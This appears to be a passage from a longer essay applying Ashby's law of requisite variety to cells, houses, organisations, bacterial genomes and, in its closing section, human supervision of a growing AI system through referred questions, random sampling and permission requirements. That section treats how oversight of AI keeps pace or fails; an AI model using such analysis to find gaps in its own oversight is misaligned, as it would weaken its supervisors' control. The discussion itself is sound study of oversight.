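Some ways of sending information use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Inside a cell, one kind of molecule often controls another by changing how quickly the cell produces it. This signal is noisy because individual molecules appear and disappear at random.

Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010), in *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, calculated how steady a cell can keep the number of molecules of one kind. In their basic model, the cell makes signal molecules at an average rate proportional to the number of controlled molecules, and uses these signals to adjust its production of the controlled molecule.

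Lestas and colleagues imagined a "control demon" that remembers every signal and always makes the best possible adjustment, without assuming any particular mechanism. Even the demon can't know exactly how many controlled molecules there are, because it has to infer the number from random signals. They compare this to judging the brightness of a weak light by counting photons. Counting for longer makes the estimate more accurate if the brightness is constant, but if the brightness keeps changing, older counts soon become out of date.

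The result is a lower limit on the standard deviation of the number of controlled molecules, relative to the average. When signals are frequent, the limit falls only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of signals. If the cell produces signal molecules less often than controlled ones, no control mechanism can reduce the noise much.

A rough calculation shows where the fourth root comes from. Suppose signals arrive at a rate N and the demon counts them over a period t. In suitable units, random counting errors add about 1/(Nt) to the variance of its estimate, and changes during the counting period add about t. If N is 1, the variance is smallest when t is 1, for a total of 2. If N is 10,000, it is smallest when t is 0.01, for a total of 0.02. Ten thousand times as many signals therefore reduce the variance by a factor of 100 and the standard deviation by a factor of only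 10.

| Reduction in standard deviation | Increase in signals, fourth-root limit | Increase in signals, square-root limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 times | 4 times |
| 3 times | 81 times | 9 times |
| 10 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |

The square-root column shows how much the limit depends on the assumptions. The fourth-root limit applies when the signalling rate is proportional to the current number of controlled molecules. If the rate can depend in any way on the history of that number, the limit becomes a kind of square-root limit. Parag and Vinnicombe describe the fourth-root limit as tight for proportional signalling and the more general limit as slack, so a cell may not be able to reach the latter. Genes can't respond in every possible way, because their activity levels off at a maximum or never quite stops. When Lestas and colleagues included this in the model, they again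 found limits close to the fourth-root one.

Other features of real cells further increase the number of signals needed for precision. If signal molecules appear in bursts, each burst provides only as much information as a single signal. If information passes through a chain of five kinds of molecule, the cell needs at least 25 times as many signals to suppress noise as well as it could with a single step. Using several signalling routes at once doesn't avoid the limit, because only the total number of signals matters.

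Lestas and colleagues illustrate what precise control requires with plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria carry and copy separately from their main chromosome. If a cell has too few copies when it divides, one daughter may receive none. Plasmids therefore control their number by producing molecules that slow copying when there are many copies. Most use extreme measures to make this control precise, such as transcribing the control genes tens of thousands of times per cell cycle.

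In this case, better regulation requires more material and energy, and the amount needed rises steeply with precision. But a cell that needs the same precision in every generation can keep producing signals at the same rate. The fourth-root law also doesn't apply to regulators in general. A thermostat doesn't have to estimate the temperature by counting a few randomly produced molecules, so its designers can often improve its accuracy with much less additional material and energy.

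Making one part of a cell more precise may also make another part less precise. Yan, Hilfinger and colleagues report in *Hard Bounds on Molecular Fluctuations in Stochastic Reaction Systems* that in a general class of reaction networks, reducing the fluctuations of one component inevitably increases those of others. A cell that needs to keep several components steady at once therefore can't regulate each one independently.

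## Ways to regulate with fewer responses

The law of requisite variety relates the variety of the outcomes to the variety of the disturbances, the variety of the responses, and the amount of buffering (K in the formula). A regulator that falls short can change any of the last three. When Ashby turned to regulators much smaller than the systems they regulate, he said that nobody should forget the option of enlarging the regulator, but he did not discuss it further. He argued that a large system is usually hard to regulate because its many parts let in many different disturbances, and that its size would hardly matter if few got in.

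### Buffering

Heylighen's examples of buffers are a car's shock absorbers, an animal's fur, and reservoirs that even out the flow from irregular rainfall. Buffers have the advantage of needing no energy, knowledge or information for active intervention.

In the heated house, insulation that cuts the heat loss from 200 to 100 watts per degree also cuts the heater power needed at −30°C from 10 to 5 kilowatts. But when the cold is steady, it doesn't reduce the number of settings the heater needs for equally fine control. A 50-watt step changes the temperature at which the house settles by a quarter of a degree without insulation and by half a degree with it, so the insulated house needs 25-watt steps to match. Covering all outside temperatures from 20°C down to −30°C takes 200 steps either way.

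For short disturbances, though, insulation can reduce the number of cases that need a response. Suppose the air outside becomes ten degrees colder for an hour and the heater doesn't respond. The house stores 2 kilowatt-hours of heat per degree, so it cools by almost a degree without insulation and by about half a degree with it. If the house is insulated, an owner who doesn't mind a half-degree drop can leave the heater alone during such dips.

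Each further improvement costs more and saves less. The figures below assume that heat loss is inversely proportional to the total thickness of insulation, with the existing walls counted as one layer.

| Added layers | Heat loss per degree | Heater needed at −30°C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 W | 10 kW |
| 1 | 100 W | 5 kW |
| 3 | 50 W | 2.5 kW |
| 7 | 25 W | 1.25 kW |

The first layer saves 5 kilowatts, whereas the last four together save 1.25.

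Buffers also can't supply what the surroundings never provide. As Heylighen points out, a reservoir is useless where it never rains, and fur alone can't keep a mammal warmer than the average temperature around it. Insulation can even make a house hotter in summer. If cooking and appliances release 1 kilowatt indoors, the original house settles five degrees above the outside temperature and the insulated one ten.

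### Patterns in the disturbances

Regulation sometimes looks impossible only because someone has overestimated the variety of the disturbances. Fewer may actually occur than seem possible, and Ashby calls such a restriction a constraint. He says that if a regulator can't easily grow and nothing else works, regulation can succeed only if someone discovers a constraint.

Suppose a water bath may face a draught, sunshine and a cold flask, each either present or absent. That makes eight combinations, and each may need its own heater setting. But if the sun reaches the bath only on still days, and bringing in a flask always lets in a draught through the door, only four combinations are possible: no disturbance, sunshine, a draught, and a draught with a flask. The heater then needs at most four settings instead of eight.

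Repetition is another constraint. A cough removes specks of dust throughout a lifetime, and the same lifeboat saves many crews. Ashby considers a bath that is subject to one of three disturbances at a time, perhaps 400 times a year. The year's disturbances can form 3⁴⁰⁰ sequences, or about 634 bits of variety, and the year's responses need at least as much. Yet a rule with three lines, one for each disturbance, produces the right sequence every time. There are only 27 such rules, so picking the right one takes less than 5 bits. Repetition therefore makes the regulator easier to design, but the working bath still needs all three responses and information about each disturbance.

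Ashby also stresses that most things have little effect on one another. If everything affected everything else, turning a page might change the lights, move the table and alter the speed of the clock, and he thought no organised life could persist in such a world. A machine with 50 dials of 25 positions each has about 10⁷⁰ combined settings, far too many to try one by one. But if each dial controls a separate part, and the owner can tell when that part is working properly, the owner can set the dials one at a time in at most 1,250 trials.

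Finding a pattern takes observation, and relying on one is risky because the pattern can change. If somebody starts passing flasks through a hatch, a flask will arrive at the bath without a draught, and a heater with only four settings may not have one that corrects for it. Some events also don't repeat often enough to learn from. Ashby's example is an observatory preparing for a supernova, which its director will probably see once at most, so the staff have to plan for the different parts of the sky, times of day and types of light.

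### Lower standards and calmer places

A regulator also needs fewer responses if more outcomes are acceptable. Each degree by which the uninsulated house is kept cooler reduces the heater output needed by 200 watts, so keeping it at 15°C when it is −30°C outside takes 9 kilowatts. Ashby calls lowering standards "somewhat trivial", but he expects people with limited capacity to do something similar. An ecologist may decide to control viral infections and leave bacterial ones alone, and a psychotherapist may have to choose which symptoms to neglect.

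Success over a long period has to be defined separately from success on a single occasion. Someone with three lottery tickets is happy if one wins, but someone tried three times for murder needs to be acquitted every time. A bath that overheats once a year may satisfy an owner who cares about its average error, but not one who wants it never to go badly wrong. If every disturbance threatens an organism's life, it can't tolerate even occasional failures.

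Moving somewhere calmer reduces the number of disturbances without changing the standard. Heylighen notes that people are less likely to die in an armchair than on a trek through the rainforest. This can work even for a regulator that knows very little, such as Principia Cybernetica Web's bacterium, which only changes the speed of its random movements. Suppose it leaves a poisonous spot with a probability of one half each minute and a good spot with a probability of one twentieth, and half its moves end in good spots. In the long run, it spends about 91 per cent of its time in good spots without ever choosing a direction.

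But a bacterium that wanders at random needs good spots within reach, and it will still sometimes meet poison. A sheltered life may also weaken an organism's ability to respond. Heylighen recommends brief, varied challenges such as cold, exertion and fasting, because he thinks they build new capabilities. His suggestion that such a programme might extend life indefinitely is very speculative, but it's plausible that someone who is always inactive will become worse at running from danger.

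### Helpers and levels

A person can buy a device that adjusts a heater hundreds of times a second, which they couldn't do themselves. In one of Ashby's examples, the owner of some electrical apparatus chooses a voltage stabiliser from a catalogue of three items. The choice takes less than 2 bits, and the stabiliser then makes far more corrections than the owner could.

A person can build a machine to do the regulating, which Ashby calls amplifying regulation. Suppose a water bath needs 100 corrections a day, each a one-bit choice between warming and cooling. Doing this by hand takes 36,500 bits of selection a year. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat supplies that much in ten days and about 36 times as much over the year.

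The law still holds because the extra selection comes from elsewhere. The thermostat gets the temperature from the thermometer, not from its maker, and other people helped design its parts. Ashby compared an amplifier to a boy who moves heavy weights by getting his father to lift them. He thought brains developed in much the same way. Genes have a limited capacity to specify responses, but they can specify a simple regulator that uses information from the environment to shape a larger one.

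Regulators can form a hierarchy. *Control hierarchy*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of a thermostat that keeps a room at its target temperature, while a second device sets the target according to whether its infrared sensor detects anyone in the room. An added level can also remove variation that the lower one let through. Arvid Aulin, a Finnish social philosopher, developed this idea in a theory of society. His 1979 paper, published under the name Aulin-Ahmavaara, first extends Ashby's general theory of regulation to cover amplification. *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993) quotes his law of that name, which states that weaker and more uncertain regulators need more hierarchy to achieve the same result.

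In an idealised case where disturbances carry 6 bits of variety and each level can remove 2, three levels are enough, or two if each can remove 3. But Principia Cybernetica Web warns that each level adds noise, corruption and delay to signals, and advises improving a single level before adding another. If each level passes on a report correctly nine times in ten, a report sent through six levels arrives intact only about half the time.

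*Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; the Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin* explains that Aulin also concluded that a society with higher production per person needs less hierarchy, so democracy flourishes as the economy grows. To reach this conclusion from a theorem about variety, he needs the further premise that richer people regulate their own affairs better. If that premise is true, wealth is replacing levels of control.

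Principia Cybernetica Web adds that when variety becomes too great for one regulator, a higher level must appear for further progress to occur. But this progress isn't guaranteed. Ashby points out that an organism that can't regulate perishes, and that this is extremely common.

### Beer's attenuation

The British management theorist Stafford Beer applied the law to organisations. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, summarises Beer's main point as the need for enough variety to remain viable. Managers can't match everything that happens in a large company. Beer's remedy includes attenuation, or reducing the variety that reaches them, for example by summarising reports or setting rules about what to report.

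In Beer's model, units run their own daily work. When a unit's results differ significantly from what it can normally achieve, it gets some time to correct the problem before an alert goes to the level above. Suppose a company has a hundred shops, and each shop's daily sales fall into one of ten equally likely bands. Reporting every shop's band takes about 332 bits a day. If each shop instead has a 1 per cent chance of sending an alert each day, independently of the others, the alerts carry about 8 bits a day.

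The shops' customers are still as varied as before, and local managers have to deal with whatever doesn't reach head office. Attenuation therefore lets head office manage with less capacity, but the company as a whole needs as much as before. It can also hide important information. If sales fall by 3 per cent in every shop, the drop in each one may be too small to trigger an alert, even though the company is losing a lot of money.

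The parts of a system can sometimes coordinate without a central controller. Gershenson compares self-organising traffic lights, which adapt to the traffic, with a conventional method that doesn't adapt, and reports that the self-organising lights came close to the best theoretically possible performance at all traffic densities. But local responses aren't always enough. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam show that when a fixed set of parts act more independently, they have less capacity for large, coordinated actions.

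### Suppressing disturbances at their source

Shutting the window protects a water bath from draughts without any change to the heater, because the bath no longer has draughts to respond to or absorb. In the formula, this lowers H(D), the uncertainty about the disturbance. Draining a pond where mosquitoes breed works the same way.

A disturbance may also come from another agent. Suppose a shopkeeper's rival chooses one of sixteen equally likely price lists every week, and each requires a different response. The shopkeeper has to take in 4 bits of information a week, or 208 bits a year. Buying the rival's shop takes one decision and removes the need for these weekly responses.

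Suppression can be indiscriminate, so it doesn't have to match the variety it removes. A prison wall stops escapes in every direction, and nobody has to predict which way a prisoner will run. Ashby's one-person limit on a dictator restricts how well he can fit responses to what people do, but it doesn't stop him from banning all public meetings. A regulator that has few responses but a great deal of force might therefore find suppression easier than skilful regulation. This shortage of variety is probably the most direct route from the law to domination.

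However, the police who enforce the bans need responses of their own, and people who lose out will look for ways around the bans. Ashby briefly considers competing regulators, each with its own goal. When a regulator's results fall short of that goal, it changes its strategy and tries again. Suppression can therefore create new disturbances, and the regulator may have to watch people who previously caused no trouble.

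Reducing the environment's variety may also destroy something useful. Other people's variety can help, as when a shopkeeper copies a good idea from the shop across the road. Gershenson cites the view of Espejo and Reyes that an environment sometimes has too little variety, and that a controller should then try to increase it. For instance, a bakery that depends on one flour mill may be safer if it helps a second mill to open.

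Removing one bit of uncertainty from the disturbances lowers the bound by the same amount as adding one bit of buffering or one bit of well-matched response, so the law gives no reason to prefer suppression over the alternatives. For both an AI system and a shopkeeper, the choice depends on what each option requires and what the regulator is trying to achieve.

### Whether the substitutes are resources too

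One objection is that every substitute for a larger regulator is itself a resource, so robust regulation may require resources after all. Tortoises need food to grow shells, insulation costs money, and helpers must be paid. Ashby describes amplification as "robbing" an abundant source of whatever the regulator lacks.

The objection is correct about most of the substitutes. A regulator with no materials can't build a buffer, and one with no access to helpers can't delegate. The objection is weaker for lowering standards, which may require only the owner's consent, and for noticing a pattern, which mainly requires information. If shells, information, helpers and consent all count as "resources", the claim is true, but it is then so broad that it no longer implies that the regulator needs money or control over anyone else.

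The first layer of insulation halves the size of the heater that the house needs, for a single fixed cost. As long as the layer lasts and the winters don't get colder, the owner has no reason to buy more. Insulation is a resource that reduces the need for other resources, whereas the objection seems to assume that it merely replaces one need with another of similar size.

Helpers need help themselves, but the total number of helpers can stay small. Ashby imagines twenty mechanics who keep two thousand rooms comfortable by maintaining the air conditioners, and a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy. The doctor will presumably need a doctor as well, but if each person needs only a twentieth of another person's time, the whole chain of support for the mechanics adds up to little more than one extra person. The total grows without limit only if each helper needs at least one full-time helper.

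The owner can also buy insulation without owning the factory that makes it. This is less reassuring if the factory might close or someone else might buy up its stock. Securing the supply is then another regulation problem, which the owner can solve by storing a spare roll, finding a second supplier, or taking over the factory.

No general theory settles how these costs compare. The Santa Fe Institute's *Laws of Regulatory Functions* research project, which covers regulatory genes in bacteria, managers in companies and oil changes in cars, treats the best amount of regulation as an open question. In particular cases, though, the comparison can be easy. On a day at −10°C, the first layer of insulation cuts the house's energy use from 144 to 72 kilowatt-hours. If making and fitting that layer took 7,200 kilowatt-hours, it would save that much energy in a hundred such days.

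## When the capacity needed grows over time

Insulation that suits a house this winter will probably suit it next winter too, without added capacity. But on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn advise always maximising a system's internal variety. Under that advice, every regulator would keep adding responses for as long as it exists.

This advice goes beyond the law of requisite variety and doesn't account for the resources that responses require. If each added response uses resources, it can be sensible to stop adding them even if the list of disturbances is endless.

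Suppose one disturbance strikes a farm each year, out of an endless list of possible kinds. A farmer without the right response loses £10,000, and each response costs £100 a year to keep ready. A response is then worth its cost only if its disturbance has more than a 1 per cent chance of striking that year. The chances of all the kinds add up to 100 per cent, so at most 99 kinds can be that likely, and the farmer should keep no more than 99 responses.

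This argument holds only if the possible loss is limited. If a missing response could be fatal, the farmer might reasonably pay for more than 99 responses, but no finite number would cover an endless list. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts that no system ever has enough variety for everything its environment might do.

The capacity needed can also grow with experience if the list of possible disturbances is endless. Suppose the second most common kind of disturbance is a quarter as common as the first, the third is a ninth as common, and so on. A regulator will meet about 13 kinds in its first 100 disturbances and about 138 in its first 10,000. If each kind needs its own response, the regulator needs about ten times as many responses to handle a hundred times as many disturbances. But by then fewer than one disturbance in a hundred is of a new kind, so a regulator that only has to do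 well on average can largely ignore new kinds.

### When the need stays the same

The capacity needed doesn't grow if disturbances have a fixed upper limit and keep the same pattern. A house that needs 10 kilowatts of heating on its coldest nights needs no more in its fiftieth winter. Similarly, the controllers in the data-rate examples needed only a constant flow of information.

The house draws electricity at a steady rate from winter to winter. Its total use after fifty winters is fifty times its use after one, but the owner doesn't need a bigger grid connection or a growing stock of batteries. Anyone who argues that long-lived systems must accumulate resources therefore has to explain why a steady intake isn't enough.

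One possible reason is that intake and needs both vary. A household that earns enough on average can still go hungry in a bad year unless it has savings.

### How large a reserve has to be

Suppose a household's income exceeds its spending by an average of m per period, with a variance of s², so that s is the typical size of the ups and downs. It starts with a reserve of B and adds whatever it doesn't spend. If the periods are independent and the results follow a bell curve, the chance that it will ever run out is about

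exp(−2mB/s²).

The chance of ruin is exponential in savings because a household has to lose its first 100 before it can lose the next 100. Past luck doesn't affect future luck, so after losing the first 100, the household is as likely to lose another 100 as it was to lose the first. The chance of ever losing 200 is therefore the square of the chance of ever losing 100, and the chance of ruin must have the form exp(−θB) for some number θ.

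To find θ, note that today's chance of eventual ruin is the average of the chances the household might face after the next period. For a bell curve, that average is today's chance multiplied by exp(−θm + θ²s²/2). The multiplier must equal 1, which makes θ equal to 2m/s². (The formula slightly overstates the risk for a household that settles its accounts only once a period.)

With m = 1 and s = 10, a household needs a reserve of about 230 for a 1 per cent risk of ever running out, and about 461 for a 0.01 per cent risk. Doubling the average surplus halves the reserve needed for a 1 per cent risk to 115, while halving the size of the ups and downs instead cuts it to 58.

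The result depends on saving the surplus. After 1,000 periods, a typical household has added about 1,000 to its reserve, and this growing reserve protects it in the distant future. If the household instead spends everything above 230, a long enough run of bad luck will eventually ruin it, after about 4,700 periods on average. With a cap of 461, ruin takes about half a million periods on average.

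A household with no average surplus is much worse off, because the reserve it needs grows without limit as the number of periods, T, increases. If it could keep borrowing after its reserve ran out, it would be equally likely to end up above or below zero. The chance of running out within T periods is therefore twice the chance of being below zero at the end. To keep the risk of running out to 1 per cent, the household needs a reserve of about 2.6 × s × √T.

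The table gives the starting reserve for a 1 per cent risk, with s = 10. The middle column is for a household that starts with a full reserve and spends anything above it.

| Periods | No surplus | Surplus of 1, excess spent | Surplus of 1, all saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 490 | 230 |
| 1,000,000 | 26,000 | 730 | 230 |
| 100,000,000 | 260,000 | 960 | 230 |

A small but dependable surplus therefore makes a large difference. The household that spends its excess needs only about 230 more each time the period becomes a hundred times longer. The household that saves everything does accumulate, but from an income that never rises and without having to take anything from its neighbours.

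These calculations assume that the average stays the same. If the surplus turns into a deficit of 1 per period, perhaps because a farm's soil is wearing out, the reserve needed grows in proportion to time. Restoring the surplus is then likely to help much more than enlarging the reserve.

### Disturbances with no upper limit

The capacity needed can also grow over time when disturbances have no maximum size. Suppose a regulator fails whenever a disturbance exceeds its capacity, as a sea wall does when a wave overtops it. If the chance of a disturbance larger than x is 1/x² in each period, a regulator with capacity x has roughly an N/x² chance of failing within N periods. Keeping that chance at 1 per cent requires a capacity of √(100N), which is 100 for 100 periods and 1,000 for 10,000 periods.

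This growth depends on how quickly large disturbances become rare. The table compares several cases, again for a total risk of 1 per cent.

| Chance of a disturbance larger than x | Capacity for 100 periods | Capacity for 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Zero above 30 | 30 at most | 30 at most |
| e^(−x) | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 1/x² | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/x | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last two cases, the disturbances have what statisticians call a heavy tail, and past experience is a poor guide to them. When the chance is 1/x², the largest disturbance in 100 periods is typically around 10, but a regulator needs ten times that capacity to keep the risk of being overwhelmed in the next 100 periods to 1 per cent. When the chance is e^(−x), it needs only about twice the typical largest disturbance.

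Physical limits sometimes cap the capacity needed. Nothing can be colder than absolute zero, about −273°C. Even at that temperature, the uninsulated house would need only about 59 kilowatts of heating if it went on losing 200 watts per degree. Floods, epidemics and financial losses also have limits, but these may be too high to help anyone decide how much to prepare.

The capacity needed grows only when the same total risk must hold over a longer future. Age alone does not increase it. A sea wall that must last another 100 periods with a 1 per cent risk needs the same capacity whether it is new or a thousand periods old.

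Lasting forever is the hardest standard for a regulator, because disturbances of unlimited size will eventually exceed any fixed capacity. With a capacity of 100, the regulator has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 periods. If its capacity instead starts at 10 and grows by 10 each period, its chance of ever failing is about 1.6 per cent.

This is perhaps the best mathematical case for the growth claim, but it requires disturbances of unlimited size, failures that nobody can repair, and a goal with no end date. Even then, the capacity needed in the example grows by only 10 units per period, which a regulator might manage on a constant income if its capacity doesn't wear out.

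### Opponents that adapt

Unlike the weather a heating system deals with, an opponent may look for a regulator's weaknesses. Suppose a fencer can parry nine of ten possible thrusts. An opponent who chooses among the ten at random will get past him one time in ten, but one who has studied him will use the tenth thrust and get past him every time. Counts of possible disturbances are more useful here than probabilities, because the opponent can change the probabilities.

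For a fencer, learning the tenth parry is enough only until the opponent invents another thrust. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that a social system with enough variety today may not have enough tomorrow, but it leaves the game theory of several agents reacting to one another for later work.

An opponent can also win by quantity alone, as with the thousand missiles. In another example from the same paper, a company that can easily answer one freedom of information request gets a thousand at once and misses the legal deadline. It needs more staff, or a rule that lets it answer many requests together.

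The effort each move takes then matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. At that ratio, one hour of forging evidence creates ten hours of checking for a court. If AI makes forgery ten times as fast and checking no faster, one hour of forging creates a hundred hours of checking.

But the court might avoid employing a hundred checkers by demanding proof of where evidence came from, which shifts the work back to whoever submits it. Similarly, one large preprint archive now accepts computer science review articles and position papers only if they have already passed peer review at a journal or conference.

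Arms races can also stop by themselves. Suppose two rivals each maintain 10 units of force plus half of what the other had last year. Both settle at 20 units. If each instead maintains 10 units plus all of what the other had last year, both grow by 10 units a year, and if each adds more than the other had, the growth speeds up. Whether growth stops depends on how strongly each side reacts, so having an opponent doesn't guarantee unlimited growth.

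A regulator may start an arms race by trying to make itself safer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a hypothetical government whose AI system for watching a border makes too many mistakes. The government sends an army to the border while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring country takes this as preparation for an attack, so the army creates a larger disturbance than the one it was sent to deal with.

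Adapting to an opponent doesn't always require a larger repertoire, since new responses can replace old ones. In *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) call the parts of a system that are identical at two different times its core, and the parts that differ its periphery. If a fencer learns two parries and forgets two others, the parries he swapped belong to the periphery, but his variety is the same as before. He has to keep learning new parries, but he only needs room for a fixed number at a time.

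### A wider range of tasks

A regulator may also need more capacity because it takes on more work. If a house has one room with four equally likely heating needs, its regulator must handle 2 bits of variety. Ten such rooms require 20 bits if their needs are independent, and fewer if all the rooms get cold together.

The tasks may also affect one another. Ten tasks form 45 pairs that might interfere, and twenty form 190. If every pair needs coordinating, doubling the number of tasks roughly quadruples the work. Keeping the tasks separate avoids most of this growth, as when each room has its own thermostat and a closed door.

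More capacity may itself lead to more tasks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that people who become richer can set goals they couldn't reach before. Someone who buys a second house, for example, now has two roofs to mend. The original house needs no more regulation than before, so the extra need comes from the owner's ambitions. Anyone arguing that robust systems must keep growing can't simply assume that the systems' ambitions grow too.

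### Regulatory genes in bacteria

Bacteria offer a rough test of whether regulators grow to match what they regulate. Many bacterial genes encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The number of transcription factors is a crude measure of how many ways a bacterium can adjust its activity.

Van Nimwegen reported in *Scaling laws in the functional content of genomes* (2003) that the number of genes with a given broad function often follows a power law in the total number of genes. With an exponent of 1, the function's share of genes is the same in small and large genomes, while with an exponent of 2, a genome with twice as many genes has four times as many for that function. The exponent for the regulation of transcription was close to 2.

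*Increments and Duplication Events of Enzymes and Transcription Factors* found a similar exponent of 1.80 for transcription factors in bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. Its fitted curve gives the following numbers.

| Genes in total | Transcription factors | Share of genes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 or 12 | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |
| 4,000 | 140 | 3.5% |
| 8,000 | 490 | 6.1% |

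Regulation therefore seems to take up a larger share of the genome as genomes grow. On the curve, a genome of around 1,000 genes gains one transcription factor for every 48 new genes, while a genome of around 8,000 gains one for every nine. The review exchange published with *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* raises this faster growth as a possible constraint on the evolution of bacteria and archaea.

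Ashby's law doesn't explain why the exponent should be near 2. Ten regulators that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, so based only on the number of combinations, a much larger genome might need just a few more regulators.

One proposed explanation compares the genome to a toolbox. A bacterium that can already digest many foods has most of the enzymes it needs to digest another, just as someone with a full toolbox seldom needs a new tool for the next job. But each new food still needs its own regulator. Under quadratic scaling, a bacterium with four times as many tasks has four times as many regulators but only twice as many genes. On this account, the amount of regulation per task stays constant.

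The pattern itself is also less certain than it once seemed. In *Scaling of Protein Function across the Tree of Life*, Gondhalekar, Kempes and McGlynn (2023) examined genomes from 3,726 bacteria, 220 archaea and 79 single-celled organisms with a nucleus. Using a different classification of genes, they found an exponent of only 1.01 for transcription in bacteria, so the share of genes devoted to transcription hardly changes with genome size.

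Their results for signal transduction proteins, which carry information from a cell's surroundings to its interior, were closer to the older pattern. The exponent was 1.72 in smaller bacterial genomes and 1.11 in larger ones. Doubling a small genome would more than triple the number of these proteins, while doubling a large one would slightly more than double it. In archaea, the exponent instead rose from 0.64 in smaller genomes to 2.08 in larger ones.

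The choice of categories probably explains some of the disagreement. Gondhalekar and colleagues' transcription category includes more than transcription factors, and they count signal transduction separately. They also count only unique sequences, so additional copies of a regulator don't raise their totals. Their findings make it hard to treat the quadratic rule as a universal law, but don't show that transcription factors grow in proportion to genome size.

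Both kinds of study have another weakness as tests of the matching idea. They compare regulators with genome size, which doesn't measure how varied the bacterium's surroundings are.

### Bacteria with stable hosts

Some bacteria live only inside the cells of insects, where the host protects them from many outside changes. If an organism's regulators match the variety of its surroundings, these bacteria should need fewer regulators. *Genomic Insights of Alnus-Infective Frankia Strains Reveal Unique Genetic Features* mentions this hypothesis when discussing bacteria that live on alder trees. Of 88 protein sequences missing from the strains that seem more dependent on their host, 14 were related to transcription. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the whole genome is related to transcription.

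The changes in insect symbionts are much larger. *RNA polymerases in strict endosymbiont bacteria with extreme genome reduction* reports that *Carsonella* has kept only about 150 genes, compared with about 4,500 in the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The paper also reports that bacteria that can't live outside their hosts have lost all the transcription factors that act on promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins.

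*Transcription Factors Exhibit Differential Conservation in Bacteria with Reduced Genomes* found that shrinking genomes tend to lose transcription factors more readily than other genes. Bacteria that moved into their hosts fairly recently still have many of the transcription factors that respond to outside conditions. This fits the matching idea, which predicts that bacteria lose regulation after they settle in a stable home.

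But genome size alone predicts much the same result. Extending the curve with the exponent of 1.80 down to 150 genes gives fewer than one transcription factor, so *Carsonella* may lack them because its genome is so small, whatever its environment.

These genomes may also have shrunk by chance. An insect passes only a few of its bacteria to its offspring. *Cappable-Seq reveals the transcriptional landscape of stress responses in the bacterial endosymbiont* describes how these repeated population bottlenecks, together with weaker selection, let harmful mutations accumulate, a process called Muller's ratchet. A symbiont could therefore lose a useful regulator even if natural selection didn't favour a design that needed fewer resources.

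The hosts may also have taken over some of the regulation. *Insect-host control of obligate, intracellular symbiont density* notes that *Buchnera*, which lives in aphids, retains most of the genes for making essential amino acids but hardly any of its ancestors' ways of regulating them. Overproducing amino acids would harm the aphid, so the aphid presumably regulates some of the production itself. If so, the aphid and the bacterium together may need as much regulation as before, although the bacterium needs less.

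A small number of transcription factors doesn't rule out regulation by the symbionts, either. *Symbionts with eroded genomes adjust gene expression according to host life-stage* describes reed beetle bacteria that have only four or five transcription factors. In winter conditions, the bacteria reduce the activity of their protein-making genes. They make more amino acids in beetle larvae, which need them to grow, and more plant-digesting enzymes in the leaf-eating adults. *Evolution and ontogeny of bacteriocytes in insects* adds that small RNA molecules may have taken over some of the regulation in such bacteria, so counting transcription factors can miss part of the repertoire.

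Symbionts are still useful evidence against the claim that regulation can only grow, because they have survived for millions of years while losing most of their regulatory genes. But a clear test of whether regulatory capacity matches the variability of an organism's surroundings would need to compare bacteria with genomes of similar size, some from stable surroundings and some from changeable ones.

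### Supervising a growing AI system

In all these examples, the regulator might grow or shrink while the thing it regulates stays much the same. People who supervise AI may face a harder problem because the AI is growing.

Suppose an honest AI system runs a large business and asks its human supervisors about any decision it is unsure of. It makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 1 per cent of them, and the supervisors have time to answer only those 100 questions. If the number of decisions doubles every year and the share stays the same, the supervisors will receive more than 100,000 questions a day after ten years. According to a common argument, people in this position must greatly increase their own capacity or lose control, even if the system never deceives them.

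Some statements of Ashby's law make it look unavoidable that a regulator's capacity must grow with the system it controls. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, states that complete control requires a regulator with at least as much variety as the system. It also says that a regulator which can't receive and send corrections fast enough will fail, however good its rules or strong its actions. If people regulate an AI system, they seem to need a new response for every new state of the system.

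That version of the law has no term for buffering, and it refers to complete control, which supervisors seldom need. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of a shepherd who moves a flock with the help of a dog, without deciding where each sheep puts its feet. Similarly, a delivery company needs its parcels to arrive on time but leaves the steering to its drivers.

Only outcomes that matter need regulating, so the supervisors may be able to keep up. They could still answer every question if the share of decisions that the system refers to them halved each year, falling to about one in 100,000 after ten years. This is more likely than it sounds, because many of the new decisions may resemble old ones, and a single answer can settle a thousand similar cases. A single description of what people want might even leave the system with few questions to ask, though nobody knows how long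 that description would have to be.

Cody and colleagues also focus on outcomes. They argue that engineers should concentrate on regulating what an AI system brings about, because it is hard to break down what people want from the system into requirements for its parts. Their version of the law relates the variety of these outcomes to the variety of the environment's inputs and the system's outputs. It too leaves out buffering, so it can overstate how many outputs the system needs.

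A fixed number of random checks can also be enough for a growing system when the problem recurs. If 1 per cent of all decisions contain a certain fault, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one faulty decision, whether the system makes ten thousand decisions a day or ten million. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* recommends this kind of sampling, with outside human checkers, for AI systems that influence many people slightly at once.

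Sampling is much less useful for catching a single disastrous decision, because a sample of 460 out of ten million will almost certainly miss it. People then need some other protection, such as requiring the system to get permission before it carries out certain actions.

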